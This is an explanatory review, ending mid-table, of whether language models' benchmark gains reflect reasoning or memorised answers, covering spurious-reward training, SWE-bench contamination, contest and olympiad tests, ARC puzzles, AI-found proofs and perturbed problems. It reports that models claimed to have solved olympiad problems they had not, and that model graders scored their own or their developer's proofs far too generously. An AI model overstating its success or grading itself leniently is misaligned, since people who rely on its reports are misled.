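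If spurious rewards work by making a model recall memorised answers, they should not help on questions that have never been published. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that builds arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One five-step problem is 45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81², which equals about 8,586.0004.

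A model almost never gets every decimal place right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it very little. The researchers used a reward that falls as the error grows:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

The error is the distance from the true answer, and the relative error is the error divided by the size of the true answer. For the problem above, an answer of 8,586 scores almost 1 and an answer of 8,580 scores about 0.5.

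Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if the reason had been Qwen's general skill at mathematics, spurious rewards should have worked on the new problems too.

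The argument has a gap because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its age. It consists of long calculations with awkward decimals and no words, and it needed a different reward. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as setting up the solution as code, might do little for a long calculation that the model must do without running code. The small gains on the 2025 AIME are a closer comparison and also support the argument, although one contest has only 30 problems.

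### Where a stored answer might come from

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the process that retrieves stored answers. They compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards, and treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards.

During training on incorrect rewards, the model became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 questions, as measured by perplexity, but worse at predicting the full text, questions included. Llama and OLMo became worse at both.

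Yan and colleagues then traced the change to particular layers. In one example the correct answer was 4. When the model answered correctly, a signal appeared in layer 19 and the answer in layer 23. When the model answered 3, the later layers still pushed towards 4, but the signal in layer 19 was weaker. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer, and that the layers after them adapt to the signal.

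To test this, they restored part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before the training. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The original model had scored 78% on the same questions, so the change removed 12 of the 20 points gained. The same change made no difference on questions from LiveMathBench.

That 78% seems inconsistent with the definition of a leaked question, which requires the original model to have got the question wrong. The model may have answered many of these questions correctly on some attempts but not on others. The definition also assumes part of what the study was meant to show, since a model could start getting a question right for reasons other than memory. Minerva, the second benchmark that Yan and colleagues treated as contaminated, is a doubtful choice because Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of Minerva's 272 questions in the test by Wu and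 colleagues.

A more selective experiment avoids some of these problems. A detector in layer 19 scored each question for signs of leakage, and the researchers weakened 50 neurons in that layer only when the score was high. This made the model get 19 questions wrong out of 128 MATH-500 questions that it had begun to get right. The detector did not respond to any of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that some of the gains depended on a process specific to contaminated questions, but the model still answered the other 109 correctly. The evidence also comes mainly from one family of models, Qwen2.5.

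### Random rewards on new problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can also help with newly generated problems, in this case arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. They used two released checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which are copies of the model saved during its training. One came from the end of the main pre-training and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with a smaller set of selected, more task-focused data.

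The researchers had each checkpoint generate a set of attempts and gave the attempts random rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy at start | Mean gain | Best run ended at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
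| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same attempts and rewards, so the difference must come from the model. A rise from 13.5% to 80% on new problems is also far too large to be measurement error, and the model can't have stored the answers. Contamination with test questions therefore can't fully explain gains from random rewards.

But the best run, which gained 66.5 points, was an outlier. It accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point mean gain over the 16 runs. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

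In a separate test, the later checkpoint wrote new attempts throughout its training, as in ordinary RLVR. The mean gain over eight runs was 26.8 points, but nearly all of it came from four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average. Correct rewards were far more reliable. They raised the earlier checkpoint's score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and even the worst run reached 61.5%.

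Both studies found random rewards unreliable on new problems, so these results conflict less with those of Wu and colleagues than they seem to. But some of Mao's runs, unlike Wu's, improved enormously, and another experiment may help explain why. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%.

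A model can't learn to solve problems from questions made of random tokens. It may instead have learned to follow the instruction more reliably, such as by working in steps and finishing with a number. Mao and colleagues think the model already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and they accept that the change may be only a better way of choosing tokens. Using new numbers also rules out only the recall of exact answers. The mid-training data may have included similar word problems, from which the model could have learned solution templates.

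*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the competing explanations and treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that the random-reward gains on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A higher score on an old benchmark after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better, unless the researchers also report how the same model scores after training with random rewards.

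### Recalled bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The models in these experiments are small, but leading models show signs of contamination too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it isn't shown. The projects, the fixes and the notes on each new release are public.

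OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for abandoning the benchmark in February 2026. Software engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests would run only if the new code contained a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

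Faults like these can expose contamination, because a model that passes such a test may be using information that was not in the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only` in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The report did not ask for it, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that the parameter might have arrived "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django introduced it in version 4.1. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that used only the reports could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

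OpenAI next had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 could see the real fix, so a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and wrote out the problem, the exact code change and the line numbers.

The other two published examples are less clear. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the right two lines for a login function, but put them a few lines too early, where they would block some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code and a comment that the fix had removed. That text had been public in the project before the fix, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark or the solution.

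OpenAI reports that all the models it tested could reproduce a fix or details of the problem for some tasks, but it does not say how many tasks. Recalling a fix when questioned also does not prove that a model uses it when working on the task. However, OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for tracking scores, *SWE-bench Verified*.

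OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of existing projects. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

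## Testing on problems the model cannot have seen

Testing a model on problems written after its training ended rules out recall of the exact answer, even when the training data is private. These problems can come from a contest held after the model's release. Testers can also use puzzles kept off the internet or research questions that nobody has solved.

A new problem may still be an old one in disguise, and a stored template would then be enough to solve it.

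A final answer can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose you draw some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line so that no three lines cross at one spot, and count the pieces the circle is divided into. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 pieces. A solver who assumes the number keeps doubling will answer 16 for five points, which is correct, and 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31. If a contest included only the five-point question and graded only the final number, this guess would get full marks. Requiring a proof would expose the guess, but someone would then have to grade the proof.

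### MathArena: old and new contests

The MathArena project tests models on new mathematics contests, usually within hours or days of the contest, which is too soon for a developer to have trained on the problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Each model normally made four attempts at a problem, and its score was the average.

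For contests whose problems have a final answer, a program converted each answer into a standard algebraic form, so that 1/√2 and √2/2 counted as the same. A language model also graded each answer, and a person checked any answer where the two disagreed.

The team looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the same contest, using human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Suppose students at a certain rank scored 80% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. A model that scores 70% on the 2025 contest should then score about 80% on the 2024 one. If it scores 95%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

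Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicted, and QwQ-32B Preview scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student tournament that developers are less likely to have included in training data. The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and students equally. That may not be true, but it would not easily explain why the results of the two contests differed so much.

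Contamination inflated the old scores, but it explains only part of the progress. On the February 2025 HMMT, models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10%. Scores rose sharply with o1 and the reasoning models that followed. Because o1 came out before the contest, it can't have memorised the answers.

By late 2025 the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, averaged 91.3% over four final-answer contests. The top 1% of students scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after all four contests, so the problems could have been in its training data. The same is true of Grok 4, which averaged 90.4%.

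Balunovic and colleagues also searched the web for earlier versions of the new problems and found similar ones for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. Still, a model could have learned closely related solutions to more than a quarter of the AIME 2025 problems, which many researchers treat as unseen.

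Chance can also affect scores a lot when contests are small. The team put GPT-5's margin of error at 2.4 points, but calculated it as if four attempts at one problem were attempts at four different problems. A model that can solve a problem will often solve it all four times, so the margin of error for predicting its score on another set of contests is larger.

### Proofs for the 2025 US olympiad

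In March 2025 the same research group tested whether models that did well on final answers could also write proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through the AIME. The group began testing within hours of the problems' release and eventually tested 11 reasoning models, giving each four attempts per problem.

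The four graders all had experience of national olympiad teams or the final stage of selection for them. Two of them marked each proof independently out of 7 points, with partial credit for real progress. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the graders wrote one from solutions on a mathematics forum after checking that those solutions were correct. The first proofs were anonymous, but the graders could sometimes tell which model had written the ones added later.

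Seven of the 11 models scored less than 5% of the 42 available points. Those seven wrote 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 12.6 points, or 30%. The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

The most common fault was bad logic, such as a step that didn't follow from the one before. Models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. o3-mini frequently called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of one problem, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this last error on training that rewards one clearly marked answer.

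The models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 admitted that it couldn't produce a rigorous proof. The models were also bad at grading other models' proofs. The researchers gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading, then had them mark the same proofs. The table shows total scores out of 42.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
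|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times as many points as the human graders did. o4-mini came closer to the human scores overall, but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. A proof score from an automatic grader of that generation is therefore close to worthless unless people have checked a sample.

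The low scores show that the models could succeed on the AIME without being able to write a rigorous argument. This doesn't establish that their AIME scores came from memory, because USAMO problems are much harder and training had rewarded the models for final answers rather than proofs.

R1's first place on the USAMO is also somewhat suspect, because that version came out two months after the contest. On the 2025 IMO, held after its release, it scored only 2.9 points out of 42. From the USAMO to the IMO, o3's score fell from 9.1 to 7.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 10.3 to 13.3. R1's training data may have included solutions to the USAMO problems, but each contest has only six problems, so one set may just have suited R1 better.

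### Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

In the IMO test by Balunovic and colleagues, each model picked one proof from its own 32, and human graders marked it. GPT-5 did best with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. A grader who looked at some of the rejected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did far better with systems that they had not released. In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, both announced scores of 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the threshold for gold. Each system fully solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Both worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs,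 and they had to agree on each score.

The problems were new and the graders judged whole arguments, so neither memorised answers nor lucky guesses can explain the result. But familiar techniques could still have helped. Google gave its model good solutions to other problems and general advice on approaching IMO questions.

The cause of the jump from 16 points to 35 is less clear. The companies' models were newer, and neither company reported how much computation it had used. Huang and Yang's pipeline later solved the same five problems by having public models repeatedly check and revise their solutions, so the way a model is run probably accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek trained to judge proofs, reached the same standard that November.

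By 2026 the harder tests used research questions. In February, Aletheia solved about six of the ten problems in the first set from one such test, FirstProof. A second set followed in June, and the best model solved six or seven of its ten problems, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). FirstProof is more demanding than an olympiad, whose problems must have solutions that a well-prepared student can find in a few hours.

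### o3 and the unpublished ARC puzzles

Mathematics contests reuse techniques that students and models can study. ARC-AGI is designed to avoid this by giving every puzzle its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend each line until it hits a wall.

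On the unpublished puzzles, the December 2024 version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people. It later raised its estimates for o3 about tenfold, which would put the more expensive setting at around $30,000 per puzzle. At that setting, o3 wrote 1,024 solutions to each puzzle, so the 87.5% score partly reflects a very large search.

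Critics objected that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on public puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, and the hidden ones have different rules, so o3 can't have memorised the hidden puzzles' answers. The critics replied that people don't need such practice, and that GPT-4o, which scored 5%, had not been trained in the same way. Practice on hundreds of puzzles could teach a model which kinds of rule the puzzle-makers prefer.

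OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the version of o3 released in April 2025 on ARC puzzles. That version solved 53% of the unpublished puzzles at its medium setting, compared with 75.7% for the December version. It also used less computation and had been adjusted for use as a chat product, so the lack of practice can't explain the whole drop. Its score was still far above GPT-4o's, which suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on practising with these puzzles.

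ARC Prize had already released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the April version of o3 scored below 3%. People could solve all of these puzzles, so o3's ability to handle new rules was evidently much narrower than theirs. The original test has lost most of its value now that GPT-6 Astra has solved 92% of its puzzles without any written working. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

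### The unit distance problem

An unsolved problem has no answer to memorise and no puzzle-maker whose habits a model could learn. The first famous case was the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

Square grids contain many pairs of points one unit apart. In a grid with a spacing of 1/5, one unit is five steps, so each point away from the edges has four neighbours at that distance along its row and column. Because 3² + 4² = 5², it also has eight that are three steps across and four up or down, or four across and three up or down. These 12 neighbours make about six pairs per point, since each pair is shared by two points. A finer grid can give more pairs per point if its spacing allows more ways to span one unit, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured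 that no other arrangement would do much better.

The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that violate it. It was an unreleased model that OpenAI had been testing on open research problems, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026). Even the shortened version of its reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026). The solution combines discrete geometry, the field the question came from, with algebraic number theory, which OpenAI's researchers considered a very distant subject.

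Mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers said that if a person had written it, he would have recommended it without hesitation to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) also reported that the result was correct.

Quanta Magazine says the model solved the problem "in one shot". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised earlier claims by OpenAI, stressed that people were still involved in the research as a whole. Both can be true if the model found the proof in a single run and people chose the question, checked the answer and worked out what it meant.

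Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true and had tried to prove it. A model that followed the literature would have done the same, so the disproof is strong evidence that the model was not recalling an existing solution. Bloom attributed the result to the model's persistence in directions that a person would have judged not worth the time. If so, the advance came from persistence and wide knowledge of existing methods as much as from a new idea.

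### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The conjecture concerns puzzles like one in which each person in a network must choose a colour. Every link between two people has a rule that fixes one person's colour once the other's is known, such as "if Ann is red, Ben is blue". If all the rules can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because choosing one person's colour settles the colours of everyone connected to them.

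The problem becomes hard when a few rules have to be broken. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is then extremely hard even to distinguish a network in which nearly all the rules can hold from one in which hardly any can. If he is right, many practical optimisation problems are hard too. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that getting even slightly closer to their best solutions than a standard method does would be as hard as solving them exactly.

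The proof was one of 377 that OpenAI released together, in 722 papers, on the recommendation of an advisory group of mathematicians and physicists. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that most of the results came from a single prompt. That suggests that people did little to guide the arguments, but it doesn't establish how the model found this proof.

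OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic. This lets people confirm a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

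Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the conjecture for many years, read the paper that first evening. Proofs in this area usually need a code, which represents each possible choice as a long string of bits, and a test that detects invalid strings by reading only a few bits. Two standard codes are the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz found that the new proof instead "invents a completely new bizarre code" built by a complicated recursive procedure.

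This is about the best evidence available that a model has produced something new. A specialist would recognise a construction from the field's literature, and a model can't get a construction that nobody had used before from a stored template. But her verdict was a first impression of a paper she found almost unreadable without AI help. She also noted that it cites a lot of earlier work, often without explaining why that work applies. The proof may combine a new code with a largely familiar plan.

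There is little reason to think the model copied an unpublished human proof. On 11 September, Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, first heard rumours of OpenAI's result and initially thought they were a joke. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts.

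A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about 42% of the papers in the release had Lean proofs by 9 October. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains Lean's mathematical library, said that some of these proofs appeared to establish weaker versions of the papers' theorems, or only parts of them. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a misplaced minus sign.

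### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from its expected value. The hypothesis states that all of these inputs lie on a single line, apart from a simple and well-understood family.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 he had found with Claude. People contributed far more to this result than to most of OpenAI's. Alpöge worked with the model for months. He says he began with an easier setting, then steered the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

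The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, so no one could check the proof by reading it.

Torres describes how mathematicians checked it instead. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University each compiled the code independently. Others ran it through separately written versions of the checker, in case Lean itself had a bug. Two further programs compared the theorem with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's library, to make sure nobody had changed a definition to make it easier to prove. The proof passed, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

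Claude had no existing proof to recall. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI and shown it to some mathematicians, but it became public only hours after Alpöge's announcement, and readers soon reported problems in it.

It is less clear how much of the argument is new. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. On a first look, he found that Alpöge's proof draws on a large part of modern number theory. Nobody has yet identified the main ideas in its 17 million lines. The Unique Games proof is therefore better evidence of a new construction, even though the Riemann hypothesis was the more famous problem.

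### Records from a known technique

A new result does not always require a new method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and mathematicians study its rational solutions, where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. Combining two solutions can produce a third. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinitely many others, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

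In August 2026 Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that the search took days. The previous step in the record, to a rank of at least 29, had taken people 18 years. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li retook the record in October with a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) published in a post on the social network Mathstodon.

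Checking such a record is much easier than setting one, because anyone can put the listed solutions into the equation and compute whether they are independent. The answers were certainly not in the training data, but Quanta Magazine reported in November that the searches relied on a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Claude therefore used a general method skilfully, which many people would call reasoning, but its records give no evidence that it can invent one.

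### Failed attempts and hidden checks

The famous proofs show successes but not how many attempts failed. A model that solves 1% of the 10,000 open problems it tries and a model that solves 20% of the 500 it tries would both end up with 100 solutions, and the two announcements would look the same. We can't calculate a success rate from OpenAI's total of 377 without knowing how many problems its models attempted, and some of the 377 may turn out to be wrong when checked.

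The studies that count failures report very different success rates. Aletheia correctly answered the intended question for 13 of 700 problems listed as open, while the best model in the second FirstProof set solved at least six of ten. The people who set the FirstProof problems had already solved them, so specialists could find the answers. Nobody knew whether that was true of the 700. A high score on FirstProof therefore doesn't predict how often a model would solve problems that nobody has solved.

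The proofs also give little indication of how much the models' own checking contributed, because a finished proof doesn't show how many errors the model made and caught. For the unit distance problem, readers have only a shortened version of the reasoning, and whoever shortened it may have cut the failed attempts. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to stop the model at its first complete argument, as Kang and colleagues did with contest problems, or run it many times with and without a separate verifier.

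A model that can run Lean while it works doesn't have to judge whether a step is valid, because Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it. Alpöge was also there to steer Claude away from unpromising approaches. The Riemann proof is therefore only weak evidence that the model can find its own mistakes, even though it is strong evidence of what a mathematician, a model and a proof checker can do together.

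## Testing on altered problems and adjustable puzzles

Researchers take a problem the model may already know, change one thing about it and see whether the model still solves it. This test is more controlled than one that uses an unsolved problem, because researchers can't adjust an unsolved problem's difficulty or compare it with an easier version.

Suppose six people each shake hands once with everyone else, which makes 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 handshakes. Asking about nine people exposes a solver that has stored only the answer 15. If the six people are three couples and nobody shakes hands with their own partner, the answer is 12, but a solver that relies on a stored template will still give 15. Asking for a list of every handshake among 40 people tests whether the solver can carry out a method it has learned, because it has to write out 780 pairs without missing or repeating one.

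### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly from Apple, turned 100 grade-school questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. They also wrote versions with extra conditions. In one question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In the longer version, the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and any bill over $10 gets 25% off, so the answer is $18. For a final set, the researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

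| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

The o1 models had clearly not just memorised the answers to GSM8K. o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions than on the originals, and o1-preview lost only 3.3 percentage points. Both also kept most of their accuracy when the questions had more conditions, while the two small models lost about half of theirs.

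The irrelevant remark lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, a shopper's supplies cost $291 at today's prices, and the question includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

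Mirzadeh and colleagues took these errors as a sign that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Training probably played a part, because nearly every number in a school problem matters and a model can learn to use them all. But using every number is a general habit, not recall of a particular problem, and a hurried student might make the same mistake.

The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results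 would not be significant under one alternative test.

100 questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably, so a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the new versions. This agreement is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears, because every model answered the same 100 questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would show a drop whether or not they had memorised anything.

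Długosz and colleagues did not test the o1 models or anything newer. Later work suggests that stronger models cope well with this kind of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had its performance collapse when distracting context was added. Stronger models mostly coped with new wording and formatting.

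*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways, such as distorting the text or encoding it visually. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Some open models scored zero on the distorted and encoded versions, although every model handled substituted words fairly well. These results are hard to interpret as a test of memory, because a model may fail to decode a problem it could otherwise solve, or may decode it and then recall the published answer.

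### A small edit that breaks the method

When only the numbers in a problem change, a model can still solve it with a memorised method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore included changes that require a different method. Starting with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, 12 doctoral students wrote two new versions of each, one that could be solved in the same way as the original and one that looked almost the same but could not. Here is one of the original problems with its second, harder version.

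| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Three of the ten people at a round table are picked at random. How likely is it that they occupy three seats in a row? | The three are picked in order. How likely is it that the second person sits next to both the first and the third? |
| Working | There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them sit in a row. | There are 720 possible orders. Each of the 10 groups works in only two, with the middle person second. |
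| Answer | 10/120 = 1/12 | 20/720 = 1/36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the new conditions correctly, then reduced them to three people sitting in a row and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in 10 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in about three. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
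| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The three reasoning models lost 14 to 16 points compared with the original problems when the old method no longer worked. They lost almost nothing when it still did, so exact recall can't explain most of their success on the originals. (The paper's headline figure of 16.5 points for o1-mini compares the two altered sets.)

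It is less clear how much of the drop comes from templates, because the altered problems are also harder. A model that reasoned well on the originals could score lower just because the new problems need more steps or more advanced mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) has the same limitation, since it lowered the scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by rewriting problems in ways meant to make them harder.

Huang, Guo and colleagues estimated the role of memorisation by reading 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. In one of o1-mini's, the original question had asked for all the values and the altered one asked only for the smallest, but the model gave two, 10 and 13. The percentages are rough because they come from only 20 errors per model, but most of the errors had other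 causes.

MATH also has a training set, which developers may freely use, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out of training. If memory caused the drop, the drop might be larger on problems from the training set. For o1-mini, it was 14.6 points on training-set problems and 17.4 on test-set problems, and the other two reasoning models showed no consistent difference. This is only weak evidence that memory didn't cause the drop, because the test problems had also been public for years.

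A further experiment shows more directly that knowing the old solution can mislead a model. The researchers gave models the original problem and its solution before the altered one. This helped the models solve some problems they had failed before, but made them fail others they had solved. For most models, the net gain was less than five points.

### Apple's adjustable puzzles

Increasing the size of a puzzle makes it longer without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. They published the study in June and revised it in November.

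| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
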